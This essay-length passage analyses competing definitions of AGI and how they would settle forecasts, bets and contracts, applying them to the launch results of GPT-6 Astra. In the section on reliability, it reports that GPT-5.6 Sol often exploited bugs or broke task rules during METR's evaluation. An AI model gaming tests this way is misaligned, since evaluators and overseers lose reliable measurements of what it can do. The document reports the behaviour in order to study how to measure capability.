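Whether that happens depends less on the system's strengths than it first appears. Let $f_i$ be the date on which ability $i$ reaches the full-AGI threshold, and $u_i$ the date on which it reaches the super-AGI threshold. If $w$ is the last ability to reach human level, a strict rule gives

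$$\text{length of the full-AGI stage} = \max_i u_i - \max_i f_i \ \ge\ u_w - f_w.$$

The stage lasts at least as long as the weakest ability takes to get from human level to superhuman, even if every other ability became superhuman years earlier. In this invented example, memory is the last ability to reach human level:

| Ability | Human level | Superhuman, if memory jumps | Superhuman, if memory climbs slowly |
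|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 3 |
| Vision | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 6 |
| Memory | Year 8 | Year 8 | Year 12 |
| **Whole system** | **Year 8** | **Year 8** | **Year 12** |

The full-AGI stage disappears if memory jumps straight to superhuman level, and lasts four years if it doesn't. An ability that reached human level early can also delay super-AGI. If social judgment reached human level in year 3 but became superhuman only in year 15, the full-AGI stage would last seven years whether or not memory jumped.

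If engineers solve the problem of lasting memory, AI systems may well go from having almost none to having more than any human, because computers can store far more than a person and copy it without loss. *From AGI to ASI* lists several such advantages, including faster thinking and the ability to share one copy's experience with all the others. Using AI systems to do AI research could also speed up the last steps. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that progress could accelerate dramatically if AI systems did most of the research, and they might be able to do so before they had every human ability.

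Chojecki also offers a proof that any AAI-3 system will become an AAI-4 and then an AAI-5 using finite resources. The proof assumes that every axis below its threshold, and every margin below $\zeta$, keeps rising at some minimum rate. This rules out an ability getting stuck, so the conclusion is hardly surprising. Another assumption, that the rate of self-improvement keeps increasing as long as the agent uses resources, can't hold as written because the AAI-Index can't exceed 1. His definitions also prevent AAI-4 and AAI-5 from coinciding, if the two leaps start from the system's own index when it reached AAI-4.

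The best reason to expect a real interval is that some abilities depend on processes that computers can't speed up. Testing a new theory in biology, for example, requires waiting for cells to grow. *From AGI to ASI* also discusses an "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that systems trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but not discover fundamentally new ones. The paper suggests that a model trained only on texts from before Newton would be very unlikely to reach general relativity. The Riemann proof doesn't settle whether the barrier exists, because it extended a method that a mathematician had published in 1969. If the barrier is real, individual systems could remain near human level in original science for a long time.

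They might still become superhuman in large numbers. Twenty thousand experts working for ten years do 200,000 years of work. To match that in one year, a developer would need 200,000 copies working at human speed, or fewer if they were faster. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective computing power (including gains from better hardware, more investment and better algorithms) grows about tenfold a year, and cites an estimate that the number of AI workers could grow about 25-fold a year. At those rates, a developer that could run 1,000 copies when its system reached full AGI would need between 20 and 28 months to reach 200,000. The copies would also have to be good enough at the work and able to coordinate, since a thousand average mathematicians can't do the work of a great one.

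Where super-AGI begins depends on whether the threshold is outperforming every individual or outperforming organizations. Under the first threshold, a system whose last weakness is memory could pass through full AGI almost unnoticed. Reaching the second would probably take longer, because it requires hardware and coordination as well as ability.

Companies are meanwhile adopting the higher label without waiting for a system to meet either threshold. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, increasingly speaks of superintelligence instead of AGI, and that Microsoft calls its goal "Humanist Superintelligence", meaning technology that far exceeds human performance but stays in the service of people. The paper describes this as a debate about product plans more than about the nature of intelligence. This change in labels is therefore poor evidence that any system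 has passed through the full-AGI stage.

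## AGI criteria on which a forecast, a wager or a contract depends

A company can call its product AGI without passing any test, but forecasters, bettors and business partners need a clearer criterion because someone will eventually have to decide whether AGI has arrived. In October 2026, the investor Nathan Benaich made "AGI 2027" the last of nine predictions in his annual State of AI Report. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that Benaich doesn't define AGI, so it is unclear how anyone could score the prediction. Benaich's policy of judging a prediction on all its conditions, not just the easiest one, doesn't help here because the prediction states no conditions.

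Lee contrasts it with a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which started from a definition that compares AI with the top tenth of experts in non-physical work and caps its cost at five times that of a person. The panel's median date was 2050.

The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. Definitions explain only part of the disagreement between forecasts, because people with similar training also reach very different conclusions from the same data.

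### Two questions on Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI, and each requires a single system to pass all four of its tests. The easier question, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), opened seven months before the harder one, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The right-hand column follows the copy of the harder question on the prediction market Manifold, also titled *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

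| Area | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a text-based Turing test of the kind set for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reading, or something similar | An average of 90% across the subjects in a question set by Dan Hendrycks and others, with at least 75% in every subject |
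| Mathematics or programming | 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with one answer per problem |
| Acting in an environment | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from written instructions, using a robot body |

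The system must also be "unified", meaning that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on one of the tests. This stops a developer from bundling four separate programs together, but it doesn't guarantee generality. A developer could train one model on the four "weakly general" tests and little else. It would pass all four and could discuss its answers, but might be useless at anything new.

The harder question includes the robot test, whereas most AGI definitions leave out physical skills. A system that could do every kind of office work would still fail if it couldn't build the car. But the car and the conversation each require only one successful demonstration, so a system that usually failed at both could still qualify.

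The subject test requires a model to score at least 75% in every subject and also to reach a minimum average. It covers 57 subjects, and each question has four possible answers. Suppose a model gets 95% in 53 subjects and guesses in the other four, where it gets 25%. Its average of just over 90% would be enough to pass if only the average counted, but it fails because of the four low scores. The 75% minimum also means that a faulty answer key in a single subject could keep a qualified system from passing.

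Metaculus may no longer apply the minimum. A copy of its page from March 15, 2026, in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, lists only the 90% average as a requirement. Manifold promises to use the same criteria as Metaculus but shows the version with the minimum, so its traders may be betting on a rule that Metaculus has dropped.

A system can also qualify without anyone running the tests. The harder question resolves on the first of three events: a demonstration that one system meets all the criteria, a "confident credible statement" by its developers that it can, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. The developers' statement has to be about these criteria, so a general remark that AGI has arrived, such as those made about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, would not be enough.

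In late October 2025, the forecasters on Anthony's page expected weakly general AI in October 2027 and general AI in June 2033. The middle half of the forecasts for general AI ran from October 2028 to June 2045. By March 15, 2026, the estimate for general AI had moved to September 2032, according to Longterm Wiki.

Combined with the answers to a third question, those October forecasts put superintelligence almost three years before general AI. The median forecast on the third question was that superintelligence would follow weakly general AI by 32.8 months, which, added to October 2027, gives July 2030. The comparison is rough, because medians don't add up exactly and only 332 people answered the third question, compared with about 1,800 for general AI. But the order makes sense if forecasters thought an AI could outthink people before a robot could build the model car.

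### Eight tasks out of ten

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets a looser rule for a bet announced on December 30, 2024. Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known skeptic of generative AI, made the bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten agreed tasks, none of them physical, by the end of 2027.

Four of the tasks might be expected of ordinary adults, two need an expert's ability, and four are at the limits of what the most proficient people can do. The grouping below follows the order of the list.

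| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and summarize it without inventing anything; answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text; write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without made-up facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert |
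| The most proficient people | With little or no human involvement, write Pulitzer-caliber books, write Oscar-caliber screenplays and make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries; convert published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check |

The loser gives money to a charity that the winner chooses, $2,000 if Marcus loses and $20,000 if Brundage loses. At those odds, the bet is fair only if Brundage has about a 91% chance of winning. Each has promised to donate his own amount even if he wins, so the result decides only which charities get the money.

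A pass-all rule requires success on all ten tasks. The pass-eight rule also allows one failure, which can happen in ten ways, or two, which can happen in 45. A system could win the bet for Brundage even if it couldn't follow a film or learn a new game, which most adults can do. Marcus and Brundage agree that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI, but almost anyone would notice that this system lacked those two abilities.

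A pass-all rule would cause the opposite problem, because an AGI would have to write both prize-winning books and prize-winning films. Even under the pass-eight rule, a system that did everything on the list that ordinary adults and experts can do would have only six successes and would need two more from the hardest group. One reader commented that the books, screenplays and discoveries are closer to superintelligence than to AGI. Because the list mixes tests for full AGI with tests for super-AGI, it is sensible to allow some failures, but it would be better to allow them only on the hardest tasks and make the four ordinary ones compulsory.

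The rule allows two failures, so whether a system passes also depends on how many tasks each of its weaknesses affects. A system that makes things up would fail at least three tasks (films, biographies and legal briefs) and so would not pass. A system with poor vision might fail only films and video games, and could still pass. None of the ten tasks directly tests whether a system remembers what it learned last week.

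The rule also affects the odds. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of succeeding at each of ten independent tasks. The chance of at least eight successes is 68%, but the chance of ten is 11%.

Marcus and Brundage must agree on the judges, who then have broad discretion. The judges are to consider whether each task is feasible at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried it. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but ten completely separate systems don't count. A system can fail two tasks and still meet the wager's criteria. For one task, however, Marcus and Brundage specified after a mathematician raised concerns that the system must convert all 20 of 20 papers to pass.

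The bet's deadline is still more than a year away. An early forecast by 54 people on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. *2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's forecast that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), he referred to the list again in September 2026 when answering a claim by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, that AGI had arrived.

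AI has advanced a great deal since those early odds were set. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an obvious candidate for the discovery task, but the judges would have to decide whether a mathematical proof counts as a scientific discovery and whether Alpöge's guidance went beyond "little or no human involvement".

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Large sums of money depended on the definition of AGI in OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. Under OpenAI's charter, a system counts as AGI if it is highly autonomous and does better than people at most of the work that has economic value. According to OpenAI's public description of its structure, its board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licenses covered only technology developed before then. The press reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed on a second criterion, which tied AGI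 to about $100 billion in profits.

Neither criterion sets a minimum for each ability. The charter has a "most" rule, so people can disagree about which work to count. The profit figure doesn't measure abilities, so one very profitable narrow product could reach it.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* traces how the companies changed the arrangement:

| Date | Who decided whether AGI had arrived | What depended on it |
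|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI | Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI would declare it, and an independent expert panel would verify the declaration | Microsoft's exclusive rights to the technology and to offering it through its Azure cloud service |
| April 2026 | The published terms don't say whether the panel still has a role | Much less: Microsoft's license became non-exclusive, and payments no longer depended on technological milestones |

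Before October 2025, OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration of AGI and also had the power to make one. The expert panel dealt with that conflict of interest, but the October announcement didn't include the definition of AGI that the panel would need to verify a declaration. Under a strict minimum-profile rule, Microsoft could have contested a declaration by pointing to a single missing ability. If the panel had used the definition in OpenAI's charter instead, it might have had to settle which jobs make up "most" of the economy's valuable work.

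In 2026 the two companies stopped making their payments depend on an AGI test, even though they had excellent access to the technology and good lawyers. They haven't said why, so the change doesn't show that they found the test unworkable. But a license that ends on a set date is much easier to enforce than one that ends when a system reaches AGI.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

It is often easier to show that a system is *not* an AGI than to show that it is. Šprogar (2025), in *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence*, bases a whole test on this difference. He proposes twelve requirements, $R_1$ to $R_{12}$, and hypothesizes that every system with human-level general intelligence satisfies all of them:

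$$\text{AGI} \Rightarrow R_1 \land R_2 \land \dots \land R_{12}.$$

If an AGI must meet all twelve requirements, failing any one rules out AGI, but passing all twelve doesn't prove that a system is an AGI. Similarly, every mammal has a backbone, but an animal with a backbone may be a fish. A minimum-profile rule makes the stronger claim that meeting every threshold is sufficient for the label as well as necessary.

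Šprogar's requirements concern how a system learns, rather than its human knowledge or ability to do jobs. The system starts with no knowledge of its surroundings and receives a stream of ten-bit signals with no stated meaning. After each signal, it has to predict the next one. The sequences can be random patterns, so earlier training on real-world data is little help. Specialized programs can satisfy individual requirements, but Šprogar expects it to be difficult to satisfy all twelve at once.

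He publishes the tests in full, so an engineer could build a program just to pass them. He therefore counts a pass as meaningful only if the developers didn't know the tests, and he reports no such pass so far. A failure counts whether or not they knew the tests. This makes the tests useful for rejecting a claim of AGI but unsuitable for settling a bet or contract, where the judges must also be able to decide that AGI has arrived.

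Šprogar says that a clearly unintelligent system that satisfied all twelve requirements would refute his hypothesis. That seems mistaken, because such a system would show that the requirements aren't sufficient, which he already accepts. Showing that one of them isn't necessary would require a generally intelligent system that fails it.

His second requirement, that the same signals must always put the system into the same internal state, shows how that could happen. A system that used random numbers while learning would fail it, even if it could do every job a person can. Most people would probably then drop the requirement and call the system intelligent. Failing one condition rules out AGI only if that condition is essential, and the same is true of the abilities in a minimum-profile rule.

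### Six criteria for judging a definition

The remaining question is what makes a definition suitable for settling such disputes. In June 2026, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposed a framework called DAF-AGI, with six criteria:

1. **Testability:** competent people could turn the definition into a test and agree on the result.
2. **Generality:** it requires breadth, through either a list of areas fixed in advance or tasks for which the system had no preparation.
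3. **Autonomy:** it says clearly whether the system must set its own goals. Either answer is acceptable.
4. **Comparison standard:** it says what the system has to match, such as which people and at which tasks.
5. **Stability:** the same rule gives comparable results over time, and changes don't apply to results that are already known.
6. **Governance:** this covers who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may revise it.

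The first five get a grade of high, partial or low. The sixth gets a written description instead of a grade, because a definition can be technically good even if a company with a stake in the outcome controls it. The framework grades one example of each type of definition.

| What the definition counts | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Who may revise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
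| Better performance than people on chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Varies; often whoever makes the claim |
| Economic value (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | OpenAI, through an undisclosed internal process |
| Levels of ability (Morris and colleagues) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | Google DeepMind, with no set procedure |
| A psychological profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | The underlying theory is independent, but the tests and weights for AI are open to choice |
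| Efficiency at learning new skills (the ARC-AGI puzzles) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | The benchmark's authors, in public, numbered versions |

The framework also covers the view that AGI can't or shouldn't have a single definition. This view gets a low grade for testability and no other grades, because it sets no threshold.

No definition gets a high grade on all five criteria, and the framework deliberately gives no overall score. Scoring each definition by its lowest grade would be a poor way to add one, because OpenAI's charter, with five partial grades, would rate the same as the psychological profile, with three high grades and two partial ones.

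The ARC-AGI puzzles show why stability and governance are separate criteria. When AI systems began to beat the first version by using more computing power, the puzzle designers published a harder one. They announced the change, explained it and applied it only to later results, so the governance was good. But scores on the two versions aren't comparable, so ARC-AGI gets only a partial grade for stability.

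The same distinction applies to the forecast, the bet and the contract. If Metaculus removed the 75% minimum after people had entered their forecasts, the earlier forecasts were answers to a stricter question. Marcus and Brundage changed two of their tasks, but they marked both changes on the page that announced the bet. OpenAI and Microsoft revised their arrangement twice in seven years, and both had a say in the changes, but a government that had copied their definition of AGI into a law would not have. The framework's advice to such governments is to build enough expertise to dispute a borrowed threshold and refuse later changes to it, which is much cheaper than developing their own AI.

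DAF-AGI is untested. Its author chose and graded the definitions alone, and other people might grade them differently. The grades also cover only how well each definition would settle public claims that AGI has arrived. A forecaster might prefer a definition tied to an easily measured trend, even if it is a poor public standard. A safety regulator might accept one that sometimes causes false alarms, because a late warning could do more harm.

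## GPT-6 Astra under the competing criteria

The best-known claims that AGI has arrived date from September 2026, and the people who made them named no test that a system had passed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When reporters pressed him, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans*. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI's launch materials make no formal claim of AGI.

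Three days later, Jensen Huang of Nvidia posted "AGI has arrived". AGI Society notes that neither he nor Brockman gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

R&D World reports that both men had been more specific earlier in 2026. Brockman put OpenAI "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI. He expected AGI to be jagged but to have a floor, so that it could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. That is close to a minimum-profile rule for computer work, so Astra's weakest results are more relevant to his claim than its strongest. Huang had already said that AGI existed, but he meant an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, which doesn't require breadth.

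### The launch scores

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results on dozens of tests. These five show how uneven they are:

| Test | What it covers | Astra | Best rival model that OpenAI lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (version 2) | Very hard mathematics problems | 97.6% | 87.8% (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% | 70.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional tasks in real software | 59.3% | 55.5% (Claude Opus 5) |
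| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% | 65.0% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| AutomationBench | Automating workflows with several steps | 41.4% | 31.4% (Claude Fable 5.1) |

OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort setting (how much the model reasons before it answers). The OSWorld figure covers only the tasks that work without internet access and includes partial credit, so it isn't the share of tasks Astra finished. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's page and found five results that had changed after publication. One was Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score, which dropped from 87.8% to 78%.

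None of these five results comes with a human score. Very few people could do well on FrontierMath Tier 4, so Astra is surely far above the typical adult there. AutomationBench is harder to interpret, because an ordinary office worker might score higher or lower than Astra's 41.4%. The percentages alone can't show which of Astra's abilities are below human level.

### Two harnesses, two scores

Astra's most disputed result is on ARC-AGI-3, which has a human comparison. In this test, an AI agent must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports Astra's scores in two harnesses. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's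 hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

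The usual comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% uses scores from two different effort settings. The adapter adds 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. Reynolds's test compares a system's performance with and without its aids. By that test, Astra keeps almost two thirds of its score in the plainer harness at maximum effort, but less than a fifth at low effort.

ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, and Astra doesn't meet that condition. But the adapter seems the fairer basis for comparing Astra with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, even without a scratchpad. A person who lost every unwritten thought after each move might also do badly.

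With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline for each level is the median among those who finished it, drawn from about 500 members of the public. Astra cost much more per game than the human testers. ARC Prize paid them about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each they completed, so Astra's $17,332 run would have had to cover nearly a thousand games to match that price.

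The schemes disagree about which harness to use. Burnell and colleagues would test the complete system, and Todd counts a harness once somebody has built it. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off external tools, but the adapter is a borderline case for them because it preserves the model's own reasoning within one session. If a scheme required 90% on learning unfamiliar games, Astra would pass or fail depending on the harness, and under a minimum-profile rule its label could change as a result.

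The mean of Astra's ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath, OSWorld and AutomationBench scores also depends on the harness. It is 78 with the adapter and 69 with the standard harness, while the lowest of the four scores is 41.4 with both.

Evaluators could also define the system too broadly. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society points out that a stronger internal model produced the proof and that Astra formalized and verified it. A profile that combined the two models' best results would describe OpenAI's research program rather than any single system.

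### How reliable a success must be

A score of 41.4% can mean that a system always succeeds at some tasks and never at others, or that it succeeds at every task some of the time. Neither is good enough for an employer who needs the work done every day, so a threshold must also specify how reliably a system has to succeed.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has the best-known data on this. It measures the length of software tasks by how long they take human experts, then estimates the length at which a model would succeed half the time, called the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. *tdko's shortform* gives 25 minutes for the same model at an 80% success rate. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Wikipedia's *METR* gives 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. According to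 Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), METR later revised the 50% figure to about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more tasks and they would have to be very short. Its fitted curve shows how much could depend on the answer. If $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets the steepness, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

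$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

At 80% the odds of success are 4 to 1, and at 99% they are 99 to 1, so

$$\frac{t_{99}}{h} = \left(\frac{t_{80}}{h}\right)^{\ln 99 / \ln 4} \approx \left(\frac{t_{80}}{h}\right)^{3.3}.$$

This gives about half a minute for GPT-5 and, with the original figures, about nine seconds for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 is much stronger, so it is unlikely to be less reliable on short tasks, and the curve probably can't give a reliable estimate that far from the data. A scheme that required 99% reliability would need tests designed to measure it.

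A time-horizon criterion would also need a measure of how reliable people are. METR bases its human times on successful attempts, so a time horizon doesn't compare the model's success rate with an expert's. If experts complete only 80% of eight-hour tasks, requiring 99% success at that length would be a threshold for super-AGI.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as success. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, the model often exploited bugs or broke the rules of a task. METR got a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted those runs as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considers none of the three a robust measurement. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting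 harder to measure.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50% time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes when the model can't write out its reasoning. This estimate isn't comparable to METR's figures, which are for models that can.

Astra's results in everyday programming are less impressive than its launch scores. In a trial by GitLab, a software company, Astra finished every run, but its code passed the tests on only 63.3% of tasks, compared with 76.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was faster, however, and scored higher than Sol on OpenAI's published coding benchmarks. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* ranks Astra first overall and in mathematics but behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

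OpenAI has published success rates for its coding agents on its own researchers' work, which *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) summarizes. The agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success also varied greatly by type of task:

| Type of task | Success rate |
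|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of models | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

These are all jobs within one profession, so even "AI research" may be too broad to count as one ability in a profile. The figures cover OpenAI's agents in general, not Astra alone, and the company warns that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved.

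Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark time horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real work, and that the gap is widening. Part of the gap arises because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that none of the tasks involve other agents and very few penalize mistakes. A minimum-profile rule based on benchmarks could therefore place a system in a stage even if it fails most of the corresponding work.

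### What each scheme would need

The table sets the results from OpenAI and ARC Prize against the main schemes. The last column lists what those results leave out.

| Scheme and stage | What the rule requires | Relevant results for Astra | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | Median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Mathematics, coding, science, computer use | An agreed task list; comparison with skilled adults |
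| Hendrycks and colleagues, AGI | Full marks on ten abilities | Mathematics, visual puzzles, long documents | Memory between sessions; hearing; timed comparison with people |
| Chojecki, AAI-4 | A minimum on each of nine axes, plus lasting self-improvement | Tests related to planning and tool use | All nine axis scores; the maintenance and expansion tests |
| Burnell and colleagues, above every median | Better than half of a sample of adults on ten faculties | Fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | Percentiles for all ten faculties |
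| Legg, minimal AGI | No failure at anything people can typically do | ARC-AGI-3 | The full set of typical tasks; the months-long search for failures |
| Metaculus, "general" AI | Four tests passed by one system | Related coding tests | All four tests, including the conversation and the model car |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten agreed tasks | Help with new mathematical results | Judged attempts at the ten tasks |
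| OpenAI's charter | Better than humans at most economically valuable work | AutomationBench, Agents' Last Exam | Human scores; a measure of how much work the tests represent |
| ARC Prize | Ability to learn any human skill as efficiently as a person | Efficient learning of new games | Skills outside closed, rule-bound games |

The missing scores matter more than any score in the table, because a system can't be assigned a stage under a minimum-profile rule if even one required score is missing. Every strict scheme here has several missing. The results therefore don't support classifying GPT-6 Astra as full AGI, but the missing scores don't rule it out either, since those abilities weren't tested.

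Emerging AGI, the lowest general level on the DeepMind grid, is easier to reach. Morris and colleagues gave the chatbots of 2023 that rating by judgment, without a benchmark, and the same kind of judgment would presumably put Astra at least that high. The tests and human comparisons needed to determine whether Astra is a Competent AGI don't exist yet.

Several launch results don't fill the gaps they appear to fill. Astra scored 100% on a test of finding details in texts of up to about 500,000 tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads), and 96.3% on longer ones. Those texts were in the context window, so the scores are little evidence of what Astra would remember in a new session. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, lets Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of its work after the window fills up. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call this a contortion and test Astra without it.

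OpenAI also reports a 4.2% hallucination rate for Astra, just under Hendrycks and colleagues' 5% limit for made-up facts, but that figure appears to measure false claims about the model's own capabilities. The launch results include no hearing test; the closest is reading printed string quartet scores, which tests vision.

Memory is the most important missing score. Even if Astra earned full marks on the other nine abilities, its AGI Score could be anywhere from 90 to 100 and its coherence score anywhere from about 38 to 100. A two-day memory test would narrow both ranges considerably and would be cheap compared with the ARC-AGI-3 runs.

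The closest result for the bet between Marcus and Brundage is a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186, improving on the previous bound of 240. Astra helped find the proof, so it raises the same questions for the judges as the Riemann proof does.

### The verdicts of others

AGI Society compared Astra with tests of intelligence proposed since Turing's imitation game and concluded that there is no generally accepted test for AGI. It found direct evidence from Astra on several of the proposed dimensions but not on others. It relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for a test of whether a machine can originate something its designers can't explain. That evidence is a reasonable guide but a poor substitute for Astra's own scores, since GitLab's trial shows that Astra can do worse than its predecessor.

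*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the advisory firm Forrester, places Astra at "competent", the first of four stages. It uses a definition from August 2025 that requires a system to learn new skills, collaborate and build software tools.

- **Tool-building:** Astra passes because it wrote its own software libraries while playing the ARC games.
- **Self-learning:** it barely passes, because it learns within a session but loses what it learned when the run ends.
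- **Collaboration:** it can clarify goals by asking questions, though unreliably, and it doesn't adapt to a colleague over months.

This is a minimum-profile rule with low thresholds. Forrester's first stage requires effective work in a specific domain under close supervision, far less than "Competent AGI" on the DeepMind grid, despite the shared word. The stage also includes carrying out related tasks over days, for which the analysts give no evidence. Their evidence for tool-building comes from a third harness, in which ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, but the 62.7% they cite alongside it comes from the standard harness. If the harness counts as part of the system, the verdict combines results from different systems.

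Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempt to settle a scientific question by corporate decree. He objects that Huang named no test, and this objection would hold even if Astra later passed one. Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he helped to develop the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues but then judged Astra by his ten-task bet, parts of which seem closer to superintelligence. Huang's claim is also unsupported under the earlier definition, since Astra has no published score of 100% on it.

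ARC Prize also declines to call Astra AGI, although it considers the model a step change. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", The Next Web reports. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) calls Astra "Proto-AGI" because the evidence shows rapid learning and computer use but not consistent ability across the range of real-life situations.

Musser interviewed three researchers for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, and they disagree about what, if anything, is missing. Ben Goertzel, who has long worked on AGI, says that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach objects to how current systems learn, arguing that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet first. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google still believes, as he did in 2023, that AGI arrived with large language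 models. Higher scores on the existing tests would not necessarily change Goertzel's or Bach's view, because Goertzel's criterion is creativity and Bach's is efficiency.

### Newer models

By late November, GPT-6 Astra was no longer OpenAI's newest model. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the company abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that this is the first model OpenAI has released with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement. The rating is relevant to Chojecki's self-improvement requirement, but his levels also require axis scores and week-long tests.

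*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from One Useful Thing, gives a more detailed verdict on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It defines AGI as AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer, and calls Fable "almost" AGI. Its author, a professor of entrepreneurship, gave the model several long projects. He said its business plan would have impressed him if a team of MBA students had written it, and he thought its original research was better than most second-year doctoral work.

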